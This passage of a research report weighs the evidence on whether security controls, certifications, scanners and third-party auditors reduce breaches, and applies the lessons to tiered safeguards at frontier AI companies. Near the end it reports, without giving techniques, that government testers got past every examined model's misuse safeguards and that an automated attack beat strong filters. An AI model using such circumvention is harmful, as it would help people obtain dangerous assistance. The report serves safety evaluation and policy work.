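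An ordinary regression estimates the second equation directly, but its estimate of β is biased because ε includes factors, such as an earlier break-in, that also raise S. The instrumental method instead substitutes the first equation into the second. The coefficient on I is then β × δ, the difference in incident rates between firms that implemented the guidance and similar firms that did not. The first equation gives δ, the difference in their controls, and dividing β × δ by δ gives β.

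Gandal and colleagues ran the analysis a second time, replacing the number of controls with a yes-or-no measure of whether the firm had all six basic controls: strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor login, malware detection, encryption, and software that its maker still supports.

| Measure of controls | β, ordinary regression | δ, effect of the guidance on controls | β, instrumental method |
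|---|---|---|---|
| Number of controls, out of 20 | +0.023 | 1.242 | −0.047 |
| All six basic controls | +0.095 | 0.154 | −0.379 |

In the ordinary regression, each extra control is associated with a 2.3-point higher chance of an incident, but with the instrumental method, each one lowers the chance by 4.7 points. For the riskiest firms, which are large, earn high revenues, sell online and use cloud services, the model implies that adopting all six basic controls cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

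That large estimate comes from a small difference. Multiplying δ by the instrumental β in either row of the table gives −0.058, which means that, after adjustment, firms that had implemented the guidance were 5.8 percentage points less likely to report an incident than firms that had not. (The raw rates were 42% and 49%.) The guidance raised the share of firms with all six basic controls by only 15.4 points, so the method attributes the whole 5.8-point difference to that minority of firms and multiplies it by about 6.5.

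The estimate is also imprecise. Its p-value is 0.09, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of one more control runs from about a 10-point reduction to a 1-point increase. Gandal and colleagues prefer a one-sided test, under which the result is significant at the usual 5% level.

The bigger worry is the assumption that the guidance affected incidents only through the controls that firms marked on the survey. Gandal and colleagues treat a "yes" as a sign of vigilance, not as proof that a firm followed all 140 pages, and argue that vigilance reduces incidents only by leading a firm to adopt precautions. But a vigilant firm surely does other things, such as installing updates on the day they come out, checking that its backups work and reading its alerts. None of this appears in the 20 yes-or-no answers, so the method attributes any effect it has on incidents to the controls.

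In Gandal and colleagues' data, among firms with all six basic controls, 47% of those that had implemented the guidance reported an incident, compared with 65% of those that had not. They attribute the difference to timing, since many of the less vigilant firms probably added their controls after an attack. The difference could also arise if firms that report the same controls are protected to very different degrees.

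They acknowledge that the instrument is imperfect, because some firms may have implemented the guidance in response to an incident. They call their estimate conservative because this would make the controls look less effective than they are. But vigilance biases the estimate in the other direction, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

The outcome measure is also awkward, because "handling" an attack includes attempts that failed. Controls mostly prevent attacks from succeeding, and are much less effective at deterring attempts, although good automatic defences may mean that staff don't have to respond. Only about one in ten of the firms that handled an incident reported any harm. The study is therefore decent evidence that security precautions help, but weak evidence about how much serious damage they prevent.

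### The 92% figure for Cyber Essentials

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme has the most impressive statistic in this field. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, an October 2024 speech marking the scheme's tenth anniversary, Feryal Clark, then the minister for cyber security, said that organisations with a certificate were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without one. Clark said the government had always believed the scheme worked, and "we can now prove that it does."

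The 92% figure comes from the company that provides the free cyber insurance certified organisations can get through the scheme, according to Anne W's *A decade of Cyber Essentials*. Anne W is head of industry assurance at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that oversees the scheme. IASME, the company that runs the scheme, had announced the same figure in its *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024), a month before Clark's speech.

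The groups being compared are much less clear. One consists of certified organisations with the free policy, which provides £25,000 of cover. According to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*, these organisations must be based in the UK, have certified the whole organisation, have a turnover below £20 million and opt in. Anne W describes the other group only as "those without it", and neither Anne W nor Clark gives the number of policies or claims. An earlier version of the statistic, 80%, was better described. It used claims from 2022 and compared certified organisations with uncertified ones that had the same insurance policy. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) had put the figure for small and medium-sized firms at 60%.

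The scheme probably doesn't explain the rise from 60% to 80% to 92% within about two years, because its five basic controls have stayed the same. The insurer may have changed the comparison group, or there may be so few claims that the percentage fluctuates.

Even with identical policies, the two groups probably got them in different ways. Uncertified firms have to choose to buy cyber insurance, and firms that expect trouble have more reason to buy it. Certified firms get the policy free, and may forget they have it or decide that a small loss isn't worth the paperwork. The statistic counts claims, which can fall without any change in the number of break-ins.

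On the day of Clark's speech, the government also published the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had commissioned from the consultancy Pye Tait. It covers 606 organisations that held a certificate or had let one lapse, and 516 that had never held one. The evaluation does not supply the comparison that the insurance figure lacks, because Pye Tait did not try to measure whether certified organisations suffered fewer successful attacks. Pye Tait explained that attacks may be infrequent and that organisations are reluctant to disclose them, so it used other measures, mostly opinions.

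Of the scheme's users, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats, a result Clark also quoted. Yet organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their own security, and the evaluators suspected that many of them were overconfident. The two groups were also recruited differently, which makes them hard to compare closely. Certification bodies forwarded a link to their own customers to recruit the users, while most of the comparison group came from telephone calls, in which 6% of the organisations contacted gave an interview. The evaluators weighted the comparison group to resemble the users in size and location, but could not match the organisations in any more detail.

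The evaluation is more useful as evidence about who signs up. Users rated their worry about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for firms that had never been certified. Users also thought they would very likely have put the controls in place without the certificate. If they were right, much of the difference between certified and uncertified firms would exist without the scheme. But 35% said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it, so unusual caution was not their main reason for signing up.

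Certification to a longer, more demanding security standard evidently doesn't guarantee that an organisation has the basic controls in place. The evaluators found a small group of 53 organisations that were certified to ISO 27001, a much broader international standard for managing information security, but not to Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls.

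### How much of the gap self-selection could produce

Suppose that certification does nothing at all. Insured firms are either careful or careless, and careful firms claim less often whether or not they have a certificate. If careful firms make up a share p of some group, and the two kinds of firm claim at yearly rates a and b, then

the group's claim rate = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

In an invented example of strong selection, careful firms file claims at a rate of 0.5% a year and careless firms at 5%. Careful firms make up 90% of the certified group and 20% of the uncertified group.

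- Certified: 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95%.
- Uncertified: 0.2 × 0.5% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.1%.

The certified firms make 77% fewer claims even though certification has not reduced their risk. The table adds two milder cases. Its last column shows how much certification would have to reduce risk, on top of the effect of selection, for the total gap to reach 92%. This assumes that certification reduces risk by the same proportion for both kinds of firm.

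| Selection | Claim rates, careful and careless | Careful share, certified and uncertified | Gap if certification does nothing | Real reduction needed for a 92% gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2% and 4% | 70% and 40% | 19% | 90% |
| Moderate | 1% and 4% | 80% and 20% | 53% | 83% |
| Strong | 0.5% and 5% | 90% and 20% | 77% | 65% |

Even if every certified firm were careful and every uncertified one careless, this kind of self-selection could produce a 92% gap by itself only if careless firms made claims at least 12.5 times as often as careful ones. That is a large difference, though firms do vary widely. In the Israeli data, about 20% of small, low-revenue firms with little internet presence had handled an incident, compared with more than 80% of large, exposed ones, a fourfold difference before accounting for how careful their managers are.

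Other biases can add to selection. Suppose that, after the same break-in, a firm with a free £25,000 policy is half as likely to file a claim as a firm that paid for its insurance. In the strong case, certification would then need to reduce risk by only 31% to produce the 92% gap. The scheme probably does prevent some claims, since explaining away the whole gap requires several strong assumptions at once. But 92% very likely overstates the effect of the controls, perhaps by a factor of two or three.

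Even a perfect estimate would apply only partly to frontier AI, because DSIT says that Cyber Essentials, like the federal baselines, does not address advanced, targeted attacks.

### Hospitals that buy security and hospitals that use it

Researchers have often studied American hospitals because the law requires them to disclose breaches and an industry body collects detailed data on the technology they buy. Kwon and Johnson addressed the timing problem in a study published in 2014. Johnson explains in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* that they examined the security investments and breach histories of 2,386 hospitals over five years. They separated proactive investments, made before a hospital had any breach, from reactive ones, made in response to a breach.

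Kwon and Johnson found that hospitals' proactive security investments were associated with lower failure rates than reactive ones and were more cost-effective. According to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a set of course notes, the study covered 2005 to 2009 and used a Cox proportional hazards model. Each time a hospital suffers a breach, such a model compares it with all the hospitals still at risk at that moment. From these comparisons, it estimates how much each characteristic, such as having invested early, multiplies the risk of a breach.

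Sorting investments by date is a sensible way to account for firms that buy security after a break-in, but it does less to correct for self-selection. Hospitals that invest in security before an incident probably have better managers than those that wait, and hospitals that invest after a break-in are already known to be vulnerable.

*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) studied a larger group, more than 5,000 hospitals with 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. It found that more security technology did not directly reduce breaches, contrary to the researchers' expectations, and helped only at some hospitals.

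Angst and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing symbolic from substantive adoption. A substantive adopter builds a practice into its daily work, while a symbolic adopter acquires it mainly to look respectable to regulators, owners or peers and keeps it apart from what staff do. Control theater is symbolic adoption seen from the assessor's side. Angst and colleagues compare symbolic adoption to a house with an alarm company's sticker in the window and no alarm. In a hospital, it might be a security product that nobody has connected to the other systems, or one that staff have never learned to use.

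No database records which hospitals adopt security measures only for show, so Angst and colleagues inferred it with a growth mixture model. The model assumes that hospitals belong to a few hidden groups, each with its own curve for the chance of a breach over time. It estimates these curves together with how a hospital's characteristics affect its odds of belonging to each group. Two groups fitted the data well. Hospitals in one group, which Angst and colleagues called symbolic adopters, tended to be older, smaller, for-profit, religious and non-teaching, to belong to small hospital chains and to be less adventurous with technology. In the other group, investment in security did reduce breaches, though only after some time.

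Block, one of the researchers, said in the University of Alberta's *Integrating IT security into corporate culture is hard to do well* (2018) that symbolic adopters "actually have fewer data breaches" than hospitals that take security more seriously. This is compatible with the paper's apparently opposite conclusion if serious adopters do worse at first and better later, and the university's headline does place the benefit "in long run". Perhaps new systems disrupt a hospital's routines while the staff learn them, or perhaps a hospital that starts monitoring its network properly finds breaches it would previously have missed. A regulator who judged a new baseline by its first year or two could easily mistake either effect for failure.

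The study's weak point is its label "symbolic adopters" for one group of hospitals. The model sorts hospitals partly by their breach histories, and the researchers chose the label because theory predicts that symbolic adopters would have that group's characteristics. Nobody visited the hospitals to check whether their security systems were in use. "Small, older hospitals with little money for technical staff" would describe much the same group without implying that they adopted security measures for show. Breaches were also rare, at roughly 2 per 100 hospitals per year, which is little data for a complicated model.

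If hospitals are pretending to comply, stricter assessors would help. If they are short of skilled staff, stricter assessors would mostly confirm that they are failing, and a longer list of controls would make things worse by spreading the same few people over more tasks. The study can't distinguish between these two explanations, but it does give good reason to doubt that counting an organisation's controls reliably measures its protection.

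### Frameworks, certificates and views from outside

COSO, a committee of American accounting and finance bodies, publishes a looser kind of standard: a framework that companies use to design their internal controls, chiefly so that investors can trust their accounts. COSO replaced the 1992 version in 2013. *COSO Framework Adoption and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Tadesse, Walton and Zhang, 2026) found that companies that adopted the 2013 version had a lower risk of a breach for up to three years afterwards. Using it could also help companies identify serious weaknesses in their information technology before a breach occurred.

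Looking at breaches in later years is better than comparing controls and breaches at a single moment, because a later breach cannot be the reason for an earlier decision. But companies still chose whether and when to switch, and well-run ones may have switched sooner. The COSO framework sets out broad principles and leaves each company to design its own controls, which is closer to the approach most AI companies have taken than to a NIST baseline. The result therefore supports organised attention to internal controls more than it supports any particular list of them.

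Results for formal certificates are less encouraging. Gandal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Toftegaard, which found that ISO 27001 certification had mixed effects on the technical security of Norwegian electricity grid operators. They also cite Malliouris and Simpson (2019), who found that companies' share prices tended to do worse than expected when the companies became compliant with the same standard. Investors may have been reacting to the cost, so this is poor evidence about security, but it suggests they did not expect the certificate to pay for itself.

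Some researchers measure security from outside an organisation instead of asking it about its controls. Liu and colleagues (2015) scanned organisations' networks for faulty settings and for signs of malicious activity, such as spam coming from their computers. These crude measurements helped predict which organisations would later report a breach. Nagle and colleagues (2017) found that networks with more open ports, the numbered channels through which outsiders can connect, also had more activity from computers that criminals had taken over. Neither result proves that closing a port prevents a breach, since a port left open may only be a sign of neglect elsewhere. An assessor can still use that sign, whether or not the open port causes breaches. A company also can't improve these measurements by giving more flattering answers, as it could with a questionnaire.

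Gandal and colleagues refer readers to Woods and Böhme's 2021 review of cyber-risk measurement for the theory behind all this work. They write that before their own study there was "virtually no econometric evidence" that a firm's spending on defences made attacks less likely.

### Comparing one tier with the next

None of these studies compares organisations in one tier with similar organisations in the tier above. This is a serious gap because that comparison is the most directly relevant to a tiered design. Evidence that some controls are better than none supports requiring a minimum set, but it doesn't establish that the 83 extra entries in the federal high baseline, or the independent testing required for a Cyber Essentials Plus certificate, prevent any incidents that the tier below would not.

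The Israeli study does not establish whether controls beyond the six basic ones help. Gandal and colleagues estimate that raising the number of controls from 13 to 18 would cut the riskiest firms' yearly chance of an incident from 81% to 58%, and they present this as evidence that going beyond the basic six helps. But 13 is the average number of controls at firms that lacked some of the basic six, and 18 is the average at firms that had them all. The study's estimates for the basic controls and for total controls therefore largely describe the same contrast. Both also depend on the same 5.8-point difference, and a single instrument cannot separate the effect of the basic controls from the effect of whatever a firm adds to them.

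St. James's Place, a British wealth-management firm, required Cyber Essentials Plus throughout its network of advisers and reported a fall of around 80% in security incidents, according to IASME. Because the firm imposed the requirement on everyone, self-selection is less of a problem than in the insurance data. But there is no comparison group, so anything else that changed over the same period could have contributed to the fall. The figure also combines the effects of the controls and the independent testing.

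A proper comparison of the two certificates looks feasible. In the year to February 2024, 31,294 organisations held a Cyber Essentials certificate, and 9,905 of them also held Plus. Suppose 1% of those with only the ordinary certificate make an insurance claim each year. If Plus made no difference, its holders would make about 99 claims. If it cut the risk by 30%, they would make about 69, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. The free insurance covers only smaller organisations, so the real numbers would be lower, but several years of claims could make up for that. Both groups would also have the same free policy, which removes one of the worst problems with the 92% figure. Self-selection would remain a problem, because firms that pay for an independent test probably differ from those that only complete a questionnaire.

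FedRAMP's cloud services would be harder to study because those in the high tier may attract more capable attackers. A raw comparison could easily show more breaches in the high tier than in the moderate tier, even if every extra control worked.

The high-water mark might offer a way to avoid this problem for federal systems in general. In the payroll example, the availability rating alone moved the system to the high tier, which added controls that protect confidentiality. Researchers could look for pairs of systems that hold similar data and differ only in how much people need them to stay running, and compare how often intruders steal data from each. The availability rating would serve as an instrument for testing whether the longer list of controls does any good, though an imperfect one, because an agency that runs essential services may also hire better staff.

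No such study is possible for frontier AI companies. There are too few of them, and a study would need the worst outcomes their frameworks address to happen many times, which nobody wants.

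## Controlled tests of controls, scanners and auditors

Researchers can avoid much of the trouble with self-selection by setting the conditions themselves, whether by choosing the flaws, building the target, or randomly assigning auditors to sites. They have used such tests to study whether the listed controls would stop known attacks, whether certifiers notice failures, and whether auditors become more honest when someone other than the client pays them. Only the last question has had a large randomised trial, and the auditors in it were measuring factory pollution.

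### Five basic controls against 200 known flaws

*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, assessed the five Cyber Essentials controls against flaws in real products. The team drew 200 flaws at random from the 10,488 that a public database listed for the two years before 2015. They then examined four small and medium-sized firms (a finance company, a scientific specialist, a web developer and a hotel business) and worked out which of the 200 flaws each firm's equipment and working habits exposed it to. Two researchers independently judged whether the controls would stop an attacker from using each flaw.

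Of the 200 flaws, 137 affected at least one firm. The controls fully mitigated 95 of these (69.3%), partly mitigated 40 (29.2%) and did not mitigate the other 2 (1.5%). Results were similar at all four firms. Prompt software updates contributed to mitigation most often, and access control least often. An attacker could still get in through 38 of the 40 partly mitigated flaws until the manufacturer released a fix.

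The UK government's evaluation of Cyber Essentials gives a much higher figure. It cites a 2015 version of this work as evidence that the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers can reach from the internet. That is close to the share that were fully or partially mitigated (135 of 137, or 98.5%), so the higher figure seems to count flaws with no available fix as already dealt with.

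The researchers reviewed network designs and settings and interviewed staff rather than carrying out attacks, because small firms rarely have a spare copy of their systems to experiment on. They also assumed that each firm would follow the guidelines almost perfectly, for example by installing every update on time. The 69% therefore measures what the controls can do in theory, and a certified firm that updates late would do worse.

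The test also covered only remote attacks that use commodity tools, meaning ready-made software that needs little skill. It excluded phishing, insiders and attackers who target a particular organisation. The NCSC compares the typical basic attack to a thief trying a front door to see if it is unlocked. That thief will usually move on if the door is locked, but a skilled attacker who has chosen a target will look for another way in.

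A rough calculation counts partly mitigated flaws as open and assumes that each flaw an attacker tries is open with probability 0.307, independently of the others. An attacker who tries only one flaw then succeeds 31% of the time, while one who tries ten succeeds about 97% of the time (1 − 0.693¹⁰). A spy agency with a flaw that nobody else has discovered can do better still, since no update exists for it. The Cyber Essentials result is therefore reassuring mainly for small firms that face ordinary attackers.

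*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) uses 45 incident reports from a security company to examine how far the controls could have prevented real breaches. An advantage of studying real attacks is that the attackers chose their own way in. But the reports leave out attacks that failed, so they can't show what share of all attacks the controls stop.

### A shop website built to fail

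Under PCI DSS, an online shop must pass a quarterly scan, in which a commercial service probes its website from outside. This scan is the main independent check on most online shops. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020), Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested the scanning services on a shop website they had built with 35 deliberate flaws.

A scanner could in principle detect 29 of the flaws from outside. The other six concerned how the shop stored data, such as keeping card numbers in plain text, which no outside scan can check. Under the rules, 26 of the 29 are serious enough that the service should refuse a certificate until the merchant fixes them. The researchers ordered a scan from each service, fixed only what the service told them to fix, and scanned again until the site passed. Because some services forbid customers to publish test results, the paper identifies the services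 only by number.

| Service | Price | On the card industry's approved list? | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws remaining in the certified site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

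All six services certified a site with major flaws. None detected that the site sent customers' login details without encryption, or found either of the two places where an attacker could type database commands into a login form, a flaw that scores 9.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because they use the same scanning infrastructure, though their prices differ.

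Some of these misses are understandable. Each service sent the site between 24,000 and 147,000 requests, so they were evidently looking for such flaws, and four general-purpose website scanners did little better. Certifying a site after finding a serious flaw is harder to excuse. All six services noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, which the industry's guidelines treat as an automatic failure, but only two insisted on a fix. Better scanning technology would not have helped the other four, because they had already found the flaw.

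Rahaman and colleagues suspect that incentives are part of the problem. Customers who are tired of failing may leave a strict service for a lenient one. The card industry's standards council can counter this because it decides which services are on the approved list. It told the researchers that it warns or removes services after feedback from their customers, but a merchant has little reason to complain that a test was too easy. Services must also pass a trial on a test website before joining the list. The council said it keeps updating the trial to prevent services from learning to pass a fixed test.

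Rahaman and colleagues then ran 17 non-intrusive tests on 1,203 live websites that take card payments, and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. They could not confirm that these sites had passed a scan, but assumed that most had because banks require it. The 86% figure also makes the sites look worse than they were. The most common flaw, found on 63% of sites, was loading scripts from elsewhere without checking whether anyone had altered them, which takes an attacker some effort to exploit. The flaws that the researchers rated most severe appeared 334 times, so they affected at most 28% of sites.

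Scans also can't check most of the standard. The longest self-assessment questionnaire for merchants has 340 questions, and a scanner can verify the answers to only 31. For the rest, the bank mostly has to trust the merchant's answers.

### What perfect compliance leaves open

A standard may be inadequate even if every control is in place and every assessor is competent. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for weaknesses that would remain if an organisation did exactly what a standard required. Six researchers went line by line through the Internal Revenue Service's rules for protecting federal tax information, PCI DSS, and a security standard for the North American power grid. They found 148 issues and asked four outside experts to judge 49, giving priority to the most serious.

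| Standard | Controls | Issues found | Issues judged by experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax information (IRS Publication 1075) | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Card payments (PCI DSS) | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Power grid (NERC CIP 007-6) | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Many of the issues came from missing details. The tax rules let technicians restore a system from backup after a break-in without checking whether the attacker had also infected the backup. PCI DSS set no deadline for fixing problems found in penetration tests. It also contained two checks that applied only to organisations with a particular optional control, so a manager could avoid failing them by not installing the control.

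Forty of the 81 issues in the tax rules were in a single section, which the IRS had copied from NIST's control catalog. NIST had since updated the catalog twice. The copied section still required staff to change their passwords regularly, which experts now discourage because people respond by writing passwords down near their desks. This is a simple form of checklist drift, where the wording stays the same while knowledge of good practice improves. It could easily happen to an AI company that copied part of the catalog into its own framework and never updated the copy.

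The power-grid expert, who had helped write the grid standards, objected to tiers in general. Smaller power producers have to meet fewer requirements, so attackers can use public information to find them and attack where they probably lack controls. The expert wanted the same controls everywhere. This matters less for AI tiers if the less protected models are in fact less dangerous. But if a company puts a dangerous model in too low a tier, attackers can learn from its published framework which safeguards to expect and which may be missing.

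The review collected expert opinions about what could go wrong rather than counting break-ins. It also assessed each standard in isolation, although grid operators must follow several related ones. The grid expert could not ignore those other requirements when judging the issues, which helps explain why only one of the nine was confirmed outright. The New York City officials who confirmed most of the tax issues described defences they had added beyond what any standard required, which reduced or removed many of the risks. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) examines how organisations fill gaps in mandatory rules in this way.

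A literal reading is still a reasonable test, because all four experts had seen auditors use these standards as line-by-line checklists. A company that wanted only to pass would have no reason to do more than the checklist requires.

The researchers also had trouble reporting what they found. They contacted the IRS nine times in three months and received only automated replies, while the bodies that catalog software flaws said they did not handle flaws in standards. The card industry's working group was more receptive, and the next version of PCI DSS included a change the researchers had recommended. A baseline for AI would need someone who is responsible for receiving such reports and can correct the text quickly.

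### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the results to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

Under the rules, auditors needed qualified staff and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. Yet the regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it hardly used them. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but the measurements for a typical textile plant should have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently saving money by skipping some of them.

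Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 factories. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The trial lasted two years and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory could not choose another.
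- A central pool of money paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

For the accuracy payments, the researchers calculated each pollutant's error as

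error = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of the back-check readings

and averaged the errors across water and air pollutants. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the old system. For airborne dust, auditors had reported 93% of these factories' readings as within the legal limit, with 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. In the back-checks, only 19% of readings were in that band and 59% were above the limit. Auditors seem to have invented numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

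Across all pollutants, audits under the old system showed compliance 29 percentage points more often than back-checks did. The new system reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of dust readings at factories under the new system were still in the suspicious band, compared with 14% of back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the factories under the new system. The same firms told the truth more often when they no longer depended on the factory for their next contract and knew that someone might check their work, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

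Pollution was also lower at factories under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. This difference depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and shrinks to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

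However, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest factories had cleaned up the most, often without getting below the limit. This makes sense because a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

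Because the four changes were introduced together, the trial can't establish how much each contributed. There is weaker evidence that two of them, the accuracy payments and the back-checks, had an effect. Reported pollution at the reformed factories rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy payments began. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at factories under the old system, presumably because they thought they could be checked there too.

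Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits. They warn that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if the colleges doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### From pollution readings to security findings

An AI company that picks and pays its own assessor would create the same conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which the client does not hire its own auditor, and the card industry's scanning services have the same reason to please their customers. In Gujarat, strict rules did little good while the factories still controlled the auditors' pay. The plans made in 2026 for auditors at AI companies therefore need to address this conflict.

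Back-checks are harder to apply to penetration testing than to chimney sampling, where two competent technicians should get similar readings, because competent testers may find different weaknesses in the same network. If a second tester finds something the first missed, the first may have been dishonest, careless or unlucky. Paying testers for matching results would partly reward luck, and might encourage them to report only obvious weaknesses.

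Planted flaws, like those in the test shop, could solve part of this problem. A regulator could have a trusted team hide a known number of harmless flaws in a copy of a company's system and pay assessors according to how many they find and report. This would detect both poor skills and a willingness to overlook failures. The regulator would need to change the flaws each time, and good results would be informative only if the planted flaws resembled real ones.

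Better incentives also can't make up for missing knowledge. The Gujarat auditors knew how to measure pollution but often chose not to, whereas the scanning services tried to find the flaw in the login form and failed. An assessor with strong incentives to report honestly on an AI model's safeguards may still have no reliable way to test some of them.

Another obstacle is the small number of AI reviews and qualified assessors. With a 20% back-check rate, an auditor who fakes ten readings has an 89% chance that a college will repeat at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If an AI assessor does only two reviews a year, the chance that a regulator will repeat at least one at the same rate is 36%, so the regulator would have to repeat most reviews to get a similar deterrent. Gujarat had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year, but far fewer organisations can assess a frontier AI company, and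 each needs time to learn the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex settings like this. AI companies would also have good security reasons to refuse an unfamiliar assessor chosen at random, so every firm in the pool would need vetting beforehand.

Finally, the factories that cleaned up were those most at risk of punishment by the regulator. A truthful report about an AI company's safeguards would probably have much less effect if the body receiving it could not penalize the company or delay a release.

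### Measured performance of AI misuse safeguards

If a tier requires a filter to reach a set level of performance, as Amer and colleagues suggest, control theater is much less likely to satisfy it than if the tier only requires the filter to exist. But a performance requirement needs a measurement that different testers can repeat.

The best candidate so far is the effort it takes an expert to get around the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported such results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Its testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, and each method worked for a wide range of harmful requests. But getting around the safeguards against biological misuse took about 10 minutes of expert time on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

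A pass-or-fail test would have failed both models and hidden a roughly fortyfold difference between them. A tier could instead set a minimum number of hours. Safes are already rated this way. A TL-30 rating, for example, means that the door resisted expert attack with common tools for 30 minutes, not that the safe is impossible to open.

The number of hours depends on the testers' skill, tools and knowledge of the system. It can also go out of date even if the safeguard doesn't change. In early 2026, researchers at the institute reported that an automated attack had got past some of the strongest filters available, which had previously held up well against human experts. A requirement written only in hours of human effort would not have covered this attack. A better requirement would specify the testers' access and tools, include the best automated attacks known at the time, and expire after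 a few months unless the company repeated the test.

Hours of effort also measure only the effort needed for the first success. A burglar who opens one safe still has to work on the next, but someone who finds a way around a model's safeguards can share it with thousands of people in an afternoon. A tier would therefore also need to limit how long a company may take to notice and block a new method. Testers could measure this by using a method they had already found and timing the company's response, which might be the closest equivalent of an unannounced back-check for an AI company.

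## Audit and enforcement records: where paper and practice part

The Gujarat auditors misreported pollution because the factories paid them. Security audits can go wrong for the same reason and for several others. Interim assessments, legal settlements, leaked drafts and inspectors' reports help to explain how. Controls lapse between assessments. Organisations overstate their own compliance. Assessors depend on their clients for fees and information. Catalog writers add more controls than anyone can check properly, or loosen the wording. Lapses and loose wording are the two forms of checklist drift, while overstated compliance and dependent assessors tend to produce control theater.

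Most of these records exist because something went wrong, since contractors aren't sued for reporting accurate scores. The records are therefore better evidence of how compliance fails than of how often.

### Controls that lapse between assessments

Some organisations have an interim PCI DSS assessment several months before the yearly one, which catches controls that staff neglect until the deadline approaches. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) compiles the results of these interim assessments. "Full compliance" means that an organisation had every applicable control in place, and the "control gap" is the average share of missing controls. Nearly all the organisations had passed an earlier assessment, so staff had presumably let most of the missing controls lapse or failed to extend them to new systems.

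| Year | Full compliance | Control gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

In 2023 six out of seven organisations fell short of full PCI DSS compliance, yet on average they had more than 95% of their controls in place. A single missing control is enough to lose full compliance. If each of n controls independently had a 4.5% chance of being missing, the chance of having them all would be 0.955ⁿ, which falls to 14.3%, or one in seven, when n is about 42. PCI DSS has hundreds of detailed controls, so if lapses were spread evenly, almost no organisation would have been fully compliant. The lapses must be concentrated in certain organisations or certain kinds of work.

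Compliance failures are concentrated in work that staff have to keep repeating. In 2023, 90.5% of organisations had every control for encrypting card data in transit, but only 47.6% had every control for regularly testing their security. Testing came last every year from 2014 to 2023. The control gap for keeping an inventory of systems rose from 11.4% to 25.4% in a single year. Encryption mostly keeps working once somebody has set it up, whereas an inventory goes out of date whenever somebody adds a server. This is a bad sign for any requirement to attack and repair AI misuse filters every few weeks, because that is the kind of work organisations let slip.

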